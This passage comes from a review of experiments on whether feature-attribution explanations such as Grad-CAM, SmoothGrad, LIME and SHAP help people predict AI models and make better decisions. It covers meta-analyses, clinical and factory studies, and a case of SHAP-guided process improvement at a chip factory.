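|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
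| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient ("Saliency" in the paper) | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the biased classifier's output correctly 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% in the AI-only control. The best methods raised accuracy from 75% to about 85% on the leaves, but no method helped on the foxes. The uninformative maps made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy, so the gains on the first two tasks did not come from people paying extra attention.

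On the leaves, the AI-only control group improved from 70% in the first round to 79% in the third, while the plain-gradient group scored 83%, 89% and 82% in the three rounds. The plain-gradient group's lead shrank from 13 percentage points in the first round to 4 in the third, so much of the benefit may have been faster learning, which a longer session could have eliminated. SmoothGrad still led by 8 points in the third round. With the huskies and wolves, the control group never caught up and finished at 63%, compared with 84% for Grad-CAM.

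The participants were laypeople, and each spent only five to eight minutes on the experiment. A developer might get more out of a heat map, or might spot the snow without one. Predicting which of two classes a model will choose is also much easier than predicting which of a thousand. Developers usually see far fewer errors than these participants did, so they have fewer clues that something is wrong.

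### Several methods can help on the same task

These results contradict the last step of the sceptical argument, that attribution methods are useless because they disagree. Grad-CAM produces blurry patches and SmoothGrad scores single pixels, yet both helped people predict the biased classifier. Plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, which Krishna and colleagues found to disagree strongly on tabular data, were about equally helpful on the leaves. Colin and colleagues did not measure how much the maps disagreed on their images. But different maps can still help people tell whether the classifier relies on the animal or the snow, because that doesn't require the exact order of the pixels.

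However, the best method changed with the task. Plain gradient tied for best on the leaves but barely helped with the huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the features explains this. Plain gradient breaks up large areas of snow into specks, while Grad-CAM's patches are too coarse to pick out a vein. This is plausible, but the leaf scores are too close to rank the methods with groups of 30 people. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly on both tasks, so it is a reasonable first choice for images.

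Disagreement between methods can also do harm. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, reports a test in which 50 people used heat maps from two attribution methods to judge whether a network relied more on an image's content or its caption. The maps conveyed the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other conveyed the wrong one, so a person with both maps would have known that something was wrong but not which map to believe.

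Other research also found differences between tasks. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 experiments and interviews on heat maps for images. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55% reported a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% harm; these figures overlap because many studies had mixed results. The maps helped most consistently with finding faults and biases. When people had to understand why a model confused similar classes, heat maps did not help in any of the three studies that tested this.

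Müller counts a broad range of results as benefits, including the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated a flawed classifier lower but did not reject it. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of how people performed. The review is therefore better evidence about which tasks suit heat maps than about how much the maps help.

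### Faithfulness scores and human understanding

Experiments suggest that developers can't use faithfulness scores in place of human experiments to choose a method. Colin and colleagues compared methods' utility to people with their scores on a deletion test and found at most a weak negative relationship. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful. Two other faithfulness scores predicted utility no better.

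This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion scores are a doubtful measure of it, as Hooker and colleagues showed. The six methods also differ in other ways, such as how cluttered their maps are. On the husky task, simpler maps (those that compress to smaller files) were more useful, but this pattern was unclear on the leaves task.

Two other image studies found that automatic scores were poor predictors of how people performed, but those scores measure plausibility, meaning how well a map overlaps with the object that a person would point to. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to judge whether a classifier's labels were right. The correlation between overlap and the users' accuracy was never above 0.22. On a mixture of ordinary and deliberately manipulated ImageNet photos, users were right 72.6%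 of the time with Grad-CAM and 72.1% with a map that highlighted the main object without using the classifier. Comparing the two groups showed that information about the classifier added practically nothing.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 950 participants in total. In one task, people saw four heat maps of the same photo, one for each of four possible classes, and had to pick the class that the model had predicted. The class names were hidden, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

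| Photos | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 69% | 54% |
| ImageNet | 48% | 36% |

Participants could see the maps during this test, so it measures whether people can read a prediction off a map. That is easier than learning a rule, but many participants still could not do it. Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, which is designed to predict the class with the strongest heat map. Although the heat maps showed the answer, participants picked it only 30% to 50% of the time.

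Testing whether faithfulness itself matters requires varying it while keeping everything else the same. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with artificial data and a simulated AI. They generated jagged curves and added a peak or a valley to each at a random place. The AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The curves had many other bumps, so participants needed a heat map to find the added peak or valley.

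For a quarter of the 200 participants, the map covered exactly the right stretch of the curve. For the others, Baer and colleagues shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was correct. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. The maps stayed visible, but they couldn't reveal the answer because they showed only where the feature was, and peaks and valleys were equally likely at any location.

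| Correct share of the highlighted area | Average accuracy (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The maps' faithfulness clearly mattered. People given maps that were 70% correct or worse did little better than guessing, and none of them got more than 75% of the answers right. The difference in results between maps that were 100% correct and maps that were 85% correct could be due to chance, so we can't tell from this experiment whether small errors matter.

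Even among people given a perfectly correct map, some predicted the AI very well while others stayed close to 50%. Only 14 of the 51 people in this group named peaks and valleys when asked what the AI used, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only in this group, so people with a poor map could not tell from their impression of it how well they understood the AI.

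### Where the model looks and what it sees there

The maps in Baer and colleagues' experiment showed people where to look, but people had to discover for themselves that the direction of the bump mattered. Colin and colleagues think heat maps failed on the foxes because they, too, showed only where to look. A map can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or colour. If the ears of both species look much alike, knowing that the ears matter is little help in predicting the classifier's answer.

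To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method ranked highest and used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare the patches from the two classes. Similarity was between 0.24 and 0.31 for huskies and wolves, and between 0.38 and 0.41 for the foxes. Across the tasks, the maps helped less when the patches were more alike.

The results for leaves fit this explanation less well. The patches from Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.41, as high as any of the fox scores, yet Integrated Gradients helped people significantly. So there can't be a fixed level of similarity above which heat maps stop helping people. With only three tasks, it is also hard to rule out other explanations. For example, the fox classifier may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples.

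*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) provides further evidence that showing only locations affects what people learn from a map. Participants named the features they thought a classifier used. Those who saw heat maps mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often than those who did not, and colour and background less often. A heat map cannot mark colour as the reason for a prediction, so it may draw attention away from such general properties even when the classifier relies on them.

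Adding some indication of what the model detected, such as similar images from the dataset, seems to help. Müller found six publications that compared ordinary heat maps with maps that included this information, and people did better with it in all six.

### Tables and text

One of the clearer benefits outside images comes from tabular data, perhaps because a chart for such data names each feature and gives its value, leaving the reader less to guess. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of the two models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other judged whether a film review was positive.

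The students took two kinds of test. In *forward simulation*, they studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again, without explanations for those cases. In *counterfactual simulation*, they saw a case with the model's prediction and predicted the output for an altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. In both tests, the model was wrong about half of the cases, so knowing the true answer was no advantage.

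On the census data, LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model by 11 percentage points from about 71%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. On the film reviews, it raised accuracy by 1 point, with a margin of about 10, which is too imprecise to show that LIME is useless for text.

The first result also needs caution. Colin and colleagues object that everyone saw the examples without explanations first, so practice could account for the improvement. But students who received a combination of LIME and three other explanations had just as much practice and improved by only 0.3 points on the census data, so practice alone is unlikely to account for LIME's 11 points. Still, it is odd that a combination that included LIME did not help. The additional material may have been too much to take in, or LIME's result may have been partly luck. Hase and Bansal made ten such comparisons,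 and even if no explanation had any effect, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one would look this strong.

One of the film reviews shows how LIME can fail. The original contained the phrases "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. In the altered version, these phrases were replaced with "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the model classified it as negative. LIME had given every word in its explanation a weight below 0.04, so nothing in the explanation suggested that changing a few words would reverse the prediction.

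The students rated LIME and the combined explanation among the best for showing why the model made its prediction. However, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model better when they rated an explanation higher. User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what users have learned from an explanation.

These experiments often have too few participants, because testing people takes time and money. *ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with a language model, which uses the examples to predict the classifier's output. This makes large experiments much easier to run, but a language model may be able to process explanations that would overwhelm a person, and may miss things that a person would notice.

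*Rules or Weights?* (2026), which also tested predictions about altered cases, suggests that people can learn an explanation well and still misunderstand the model. On one dataset, guesses based on feature attributions matched what the explanation implied about 71% of the time, but matched the model's actual output only about 45% of the time. On another, the figures were about 56% and 50%. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP score cannot guarantee a correct answer about what happens when a feature changes. The experiment suggests that people use attributions to answer such questions anyway, and that on some data they are wrong more often than right.

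## Experiments on whether people make better decisions

Someone who can predict a model's output does not necessarily know when to follow it. A loan officer might predict which applicants a model will refuse but be unable to tell which refusals are mistakes. Experiments on decisions therefore compare people's answers with the truth, such as whether a patient had a disease, rather than with the model's output.

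### Separating the explanation from the prediction

A doctor who sees a heat map normally sees the model's prediction as well. If this doctor does better than one who works alone, the prediction may account for the whole improvement. Testing the heat map therefore requires a comparison with doctors who see only the prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment that compared people who had no AI, people who saw predictions, and people who saw predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but adding explanations gave no further benefit.

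According to the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons in one trial read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The prediction alone accounts for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained between the first and last conditions, and the remaining 0.8 could be due to chance. Comparing only those two conditions would not separate the heat map's effect from the prediction's.

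Even a gain over the AI-only control can have two different causes. Suppose that each case has two possible answers and that the AI is right in a share p of cases. If people follow a share a of its right predictions and overrule a share b of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · b

Ideally, an explanation would raise both a and b by helping people tell good advice from bad. But it might just persuade people to agree with the AI more often, whether the AI is right or wrong, which would raise a and lower b.

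In a hypothetical example, people without explanations follow 70% of an AI's right predictions and overrule 60% of its wrong ones. A persuasive explanation makes them agree with the AI ten percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, so they follow 80% of right predictions and overrule 50% of wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises from 69% to 77%. If it is right half the time, their accuracy stays at 65%. For a group of patients on whom the AI is right only 30% of the time, their accuracy falls from 63% to 59%.

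In an experiment with a very accurate AI, explanations that only persuade people to follow its advice can therefore appear to improve their understanding. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme example because the researchers included only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants agree more often would have raised their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have a different effect.

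### The average over many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study compared separate groups of people working with and without explanations on tasks that had a right answer. Haag left out experiments in which people had to predict the model's output, so this evidence does not overlap with the research on simulatability.

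The tasks differ in difficulty, and a gain of five percentage points may be large in one and trivial in another. Haag therefore converts each result to a *standardised mean difference*:

g = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person within a group. (Haag's version also includes a small correction for studies with few participants.) These are the main results:

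| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature attributions against AI alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples against AI alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals against AI alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| Any explanation against AI alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
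| Any explanation against AI alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

(A counterfactual is a statement of what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.)

An effect of 0.1 means that people with explanations score, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher than people without them. If the standard deviation of individual scores is about 10 percentage points, that is a gain of about one point, for example from 75% to 76%. A standard deviation of this size is realistic for a short experiment, because the score of someone with a 75% chance of being right on each of 20 cases will vary by about that much through luck alone.

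If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. The effect of 0.52, measured against people with no support, corresponds to 64%.

A gain this small can still be worthwhile. An organisation that makes 100,000 similar decisions a year would get about 1,000 more of them right, and most attributions take little computing power. But an experiment would need around 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. Few experiments are close to that size, so most cannot show whether a benefit of the average size exists.

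The average may also be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, marking studies down if, for example, they excluded participants afterwards or did not report how they assigned people to groups. Compared with AI alone, the effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect is 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. Low-risk studies do not seem to find smaller effects in general, since they found a larger effect than the others when the comparison was with no support.

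The earlier *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that explainable AI improved people's performance, but that explanations had no effect when compared with AI predictions alone. Haag points out that the 2022 estimate was similarly small and probably missed significance because it drew on only nine articles. The two analyses therefore hardly conflict. Haag's larger collection makes a slight benefit detectable, but it gives no sign that explanations have become much more helpful since 2022.

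Feature attributions are the only type of explanation with a statistically significant effect in Haag's analysis. They may not be the best type, though, since the differences between types could easily be due to chance. Ranking the types would require many more participants.

Explanations made little difference in most of these experiments and a large difference in a handful. In Haag's data, removing five unusual results out of 68 left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10, and eliminated most of the variation between studies. This suggests that large benefits and large harms, which could cancel out to give an average near zero, are uncommon.

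### Eight kinds of SHAP chart

The meta-analysis combines many methods, so it can't show whether people would decide better with the right one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in what replaces a missing feature. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total. Only one of the five datasets contained card payments; the others covered maternal health, income and two kinds of loan. For each case, participants saw the data and the model's risk score. Except in the AI-only control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak,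 moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. Every participant worked under several conditions, and the statistical analysis adjusted for case difficulty and participants' experience.

The results are odds ratios. If someone is right 75% of the time, the odds of a right answer are 3 to 1, and a ratio of 1.19 raises them to 3.57 to 1, or 78%. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For accuracy and confidence, the baseline is no explanation; for clarity, it is the average explanation. Bold marks ratios that chance would not easily explain.

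| What stands in for a missing feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | **0.57** |
| The average value | 1.05 | **1.49** | 1.17 |
| Any value in the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | **0.79** |
| Values from other cases, taken together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from other cases, drawn one by one | 1.19 | 1.20 | **1.52** |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | **1.58** | 1.23 |
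| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | **1.55** | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with selected model scores | 0.79 | **1.30** | **0.68** |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, and the ratios average just under 1. The charts did not reliably save time either. With a baseline of zero, the typical review took 16% longer than without an explanation. The only factor that clearly affected accuracy was how far the model's score was from the truth, and when the model was badly wrong, people usually were too.

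The estimates are imprecise, however. For the version with a baseline of zero, the margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. If someone is right 75% of the time without a chart, their accuracy with this one could be anywhere from 68% to 82%. The experiment rules out a dramatic improvement from that chart, but not the one-point gain that Haag's average implies.

People decided about equally well with each of the eight versions and with no explanation at all, even though the versions rank features differently and the ones with a zero baseline agree poorly with those based on real cases. This suggests that disagreement was not the main obstacle. If it had been, at least one version should have helped noticeably, and the others should have held people back. Settling which version was correct would probably not have improved these decisions much.

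The choice did affect people's confidence. It was higher with all eight versions, and with four of them the increase was larger than chance would explain. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call this a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. The increase is a reason for concern, because a confident analyst may skip a second check. But accuracy did not change, and higher confidence alone does not show overreliance. That would require evidence that the charts made people follow more of the model's wrong scores.

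They also examined whether standard automatic measures, including a deletion test and sparsity (how far the attribution is concentrated on a few features), can identify the explanations that people will find clear or that will make them confident. None of the measures was positively related to clarity or confidence, and people were less confident with sparser explanations. The analysis did not test whether the measures predict accuracy, and such a test could have shown little because accuracy did not clearly differ between the versions.

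### Heat maps for inspectors and radiologists

Two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) had much more encouraging results. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 photos of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. Everyone saw a photo of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from an AI. One group also saw a heat map of the suspected defects, while the control group did not. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one.

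Because most images showed no problem, the researchers used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on normal and abnormal images. Someone who approved every circuit board would score only 50%.

| | Factory, AI only | Factory, heat map | X-rays, AI only | X-rays, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
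| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With the heat maps, balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher for the factory workers and 4.7 points higher for the radiologists, and neither group took longer. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors gives standardised effects of about 1.0 for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, compared with Haag's average of 0.09.

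The factory workers with heat maps followed more of the AI's right predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, which is what explanations are supposed to help people do. About 73% of them did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

With heat maps, the radiologists agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points more often when it was right, but also 7 points more often when it was wrong. That looks more like persuasion than an improved ability to recognise mistakes. They found no more lesions, and the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which is a real benefit because each false alarm may send a healthy patient for another scan. Senoner and colleagues write in their general conclusion that people with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only in the factory experiment.

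Both AIs also made very few mistakes. Their published success rates imply about five among the 200 circuit boards and five among the 50 X-rays. The figures on overruling therefore depend on a few images, and different images might have given different results. When an AI is this accurate, agreeing with it more often is almost certain to help. Workers who followed the quality score every time would have reached 95.6%, close to the heat-map group's 96.3%.

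Nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was. If the control groups had known, they might have overruled it less often. Until an experiment compares stating the AI's accuracy with showing a heat map, it is unclear how much of the gain requires an explanation.

The factory heat maps also differ from most of the methods in this debate. They mark where a board deviates from a faultless one, which is closer to detecting defects than to showing which pixels influenced a score. The X-ray maps test attribution more directly, because they highlight the regions most relevant to the AI's prediction. Senoner and colleagues generated X-ray maps with two other algorithms and found them similar, so disagreement between methods was probably a minor problem on this task.

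### Following a model that is wrong

Senoner and colleagues could say little about bad advice because their AIs rarely gave any. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues deliberately included a lot of bad advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

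Each clinician saw two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. A randomly assigned half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them.

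Explanations therefore recovered about 2 of the 11 points that people lost because of the biased model, and this gain could be due to chance (the interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left much of the loss.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps used as explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could therefore see a reason to doubt the model, but most of the harm remained. Better agreement between methods would not have solved this problem, because the clinicians already had the relevant information and did not act on it.

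Senoner and colleagues suggest that explanations of the standard model added only 1.5 points because seeing a biased model made the clinicians distrust the AI. They may be right, but people who use an AI at work will also see it make mistakes, so the smaller figure may be more realistic.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why an explanation might increase overreliance on AI. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of twelve used cars cost more or less than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. About half the participants also saw a SHAP chart. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers manipulated its inputs so that it was wrong half the time. They did not tell participants which answers were right.

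This design lets researchers count *positive consultations*, in which a person corrects a mistake by following the AI, and *negative consultations*, in which a person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Over the twelve cars, participants averaged 0.6 positive and 1.0 negative consultations, so following this AI's advice introduced more mistakes than it corrected.

The paper reports that SHAP charts made the AI seem more transparent, and that perceived transparency was linked to harmful changes in two opposing ways. People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes. With those attitudes held constant, however, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes. The first link was stronger, so people who found the AI more transparent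 made more harmful changes overall.

This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it may sound. The researchers randomized who saw the charts, but not who trusted the AI or held it responsible. Someone inclined to defer to computers may rate the AI as transparent and competent and also follow its mistakes, without any of these causing another.

Comparing the groups directly avoids this problem, and it shows only a weak link between seeing a chart and making harmful changes. The correlation was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200 people. It corresponds to about 0.3 more harmful changes per person over twelve cars. For helpful changes, the correlation was 0.039. The experiment therefore gives a plausible account of how explanations could cause harm, but it doesn't establish that these charts did.

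### Whether people can check the evidence

The factory heat maps stand out because workers could check them immediately. If the map marks a spot on a circuit board, a worker can look at the same spot in the reference photo and see whether a component is missing, without knowing anything about the AI. Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people from an online marketplace who had no experience inspecting electronics. The heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for experienced workers.

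A highlighted area on an X-ray is harder to check. The highlighting shows the radiologist where to look but does not help them decide whether the shadow there is a lesion. It may even make an ambiguous shadow look more suspicious.

The clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues had a harder task. To benefit from a map that highlighted bone, they had to conclude that the model was using the wrong evidence and then set aside a prediction that might still be right. Such a map can give clinicians a reason to distrust the prediction without showing them the correct diagnosis.

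With SHAP charts for tabular data, people can often check a fact the model used but not whether it supports the model's conclusion. An analyst who reads that an age of 70 raised a customer's risk score can confirm that the customer is 70, but the chart contains no evidence about whether this is a good reason to suspect fraud. The analyst also had the customer's age before seeing the chart, whereas an inspector may not have noticed the damaged component.

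These experiments used different people, models and tasks, so comparing them can't prove that ease of checking caused the difference. A direct test would give workers the same heat maps with and without the reference photo. If the heat maps helped workers much less without the photo, that would support this explanation.

### The task and the people

Explanations can improve a decision only if the person has something to add to the AI's answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of 74 studies, which compared people assisted by AI with whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In the latter case, people lose accuracy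 mostly by overruling good advice, and an explanation helps mainly by persuading them not to.

Haag suggests instead that the format of an explanation has to suit the decision. A chart of feature scores may be enough for someone who wants to know why the AI raised an alarm, but of little use to someone who has to sort many cases quickly. As an example of rapid sorting, Haag cites an experiment by Carton and colleagues on toxic online comments, in which such explanations helped little or not at all. This account fits the mixed results, but it would be more convincing if it predicted which formats would succeed.

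In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Participants had no AI, an AI without explanations, or an AI with one of four kinds of explanation: feature attributions, similar examples, rules or counterfactuals. People were no more accurate with feature attributions than with the other kinds of AI assistance.

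Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, although people found them less understandable. When the AI was right, they made people rely on it more and reduced mental effort. A loan officer might learn from a counterfactual that the model would have approved a smaller loan, which is easier to weigh than a list of scores. But Haag's average effect for counterfactuals is almost exactly zero, and this experiment split 288 people across six conditions, so each group was small. This one favourable result is not enough to recommend counterfactuals for loan decisions in general.

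The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that some people benefit because they enjoy thinking hard. Cau and Spano measured this trait, called need for cognition, and found no significant differences in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low scores. The AI's stated confidence mattered more. People followed the AI more often when its stated confidence was high.

### Learning whether the advice was right

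In most experiments, participants never learn the correct answers, so they have little chance of working out when to trust the AI or what its explanations are worth. Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

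Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. They used the same strict standard as the original analysis, so a positive number means that people and AI together outperformed whichever of the two did better alone.

| Studies with explanations | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

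The negative result means that people with explained advice did worse than the person or the AI would have done alone, whichever was better. The better one was often the AI. The result does not mean that explanations made decisions worse. Haag's effect of 0.09 comes from a different comparison, which measures what explanations add to advice.

The difference between the two rows is large, at about 0.6, but its interval extends down to zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, a radiologist who keeps finding out that alarms are false when the heat map highlights a rib would start to discount those alarms. She wouldn't need to know how the map works, as long as it looked different when the AI was wrong. The artificial system described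 by Jacovi and Goldberg, which highlights punctuation when its answer is wrong, could therefore be useful without being faithful.

The evidence for this is still thin. Only 24 of the 172 results with explanations came from conditions with feedback. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for twelve other study characteristics and found effects in the same direction, but they describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Some of the explanations in these studies were also not feature attributions.

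Feedback is also much easier to provide in some jobs than in others. A factory can test a circuit board on the day a worker rejects it, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. It never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An organisation could train its staff for decisions like these on old cases with known outcomes, but those cases would not include refused applicants.

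## Evidence from engineering, science and legal disputes

Unlike participants in experiments on decisions, an engineer can spend weeks checking a surprising attribution. To be useful, the attribution only has to suggest something worth testing.

### A transistor factory

Hitachi ABB makes transistor chips at a factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland. Each chip goes through 200 processes, and some chips fail an electrical test at the end. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, used SHAP to look for the causes. (Senoner also led the later experiments with circuit-board inspectors and radiologists.)

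They had records of 1,197 production batches, with 3,614 measurements such as gas flows and layer thicknesses. They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict each batch's yield, the share of its chips that pass the test. (To keep the real yields secret, the company rescaled them to run from 0 to 100.) They then computed SHAP scores for the training batches and combined them by process:

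importance of a process = Σ average |SHAP score|

The sum covers all of the process's measurements. Two processes stood out: an implantation process, which adds impurities to the silicon to change its conductivity, had an importance of 4.18, and an etching process had 2.30. Of the 200 processes, 159 had an importance below 0.1.

The engineers could not set the measurements in these two processes directly, but they suspected that the values depended on which machine was used. The SHAP scores were consistent with this. Batches from two of the three implantation machines had average scores of about −13 and −11 points of yield, compared with +2 for the third. Batches from two of the four etching machines averaged about −13, and those from the other two were close to zero.

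These scores described only the model, so the company ran an experiment. It made a new batch of 24 wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts the chips, and divided them into four groups of six. All the wafers went through the same machines except in the two suspect processes. These are the rescaled yields:

| | Low-scoring etching machine | High-scoring etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
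| High-scoring implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Changing both machines from the worst to the best raised the yield by 47.8 points, but ordinary production had used a mixture. Chip loss in the best group was 21.7% lower than in the average past batch. The company's experts could also suggest physical causes. The poor implantation machines were prone to particles that damage chips, and the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine scratched the wafers.

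SHAP's shortlist was therefore right, but its order is harder to defend. SHAP ranked implantation first and etching second, yet the etching machine made much more difference in the experiment. Fixing etching alone would have achieved almost the whole gain in the batch tested, because a better implantation machine added only 0.3 points once a wafer had gone through the good etching machine. Senoner and colleagues explain that process importance is an average over past batches, in which the factory had used the poor implantation machines more often than the poor etching machines. The experiment covered just one batch, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

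Senoner and colleagues checked whether simpler methods would have found the same problems. The lasso, a linear regression that drops features of little use, kept a single measurement from the implantation process and missed the etching process. Adding squares and interactions of the measurements did not help. A single decision tree wrongly indicated that one of the poor etching machines was fine. But a random forest explained with SHAP identified the same two processes and the same machines as the original model.

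None of these comparisons used the simplest method, which is to list the average yield for each machine in each process. Among 240 batches held out of the training data, those that went through both favoured machines had average yields 22.7 points higher than the rest. A gap that large might have been visible in such a list without any model, although a list covering 200 processes would probably have contained false alarms too. The experiment is good evidence that SHAP found real causes of failure, but weaker evidence that the factory needed SHAP to find them.

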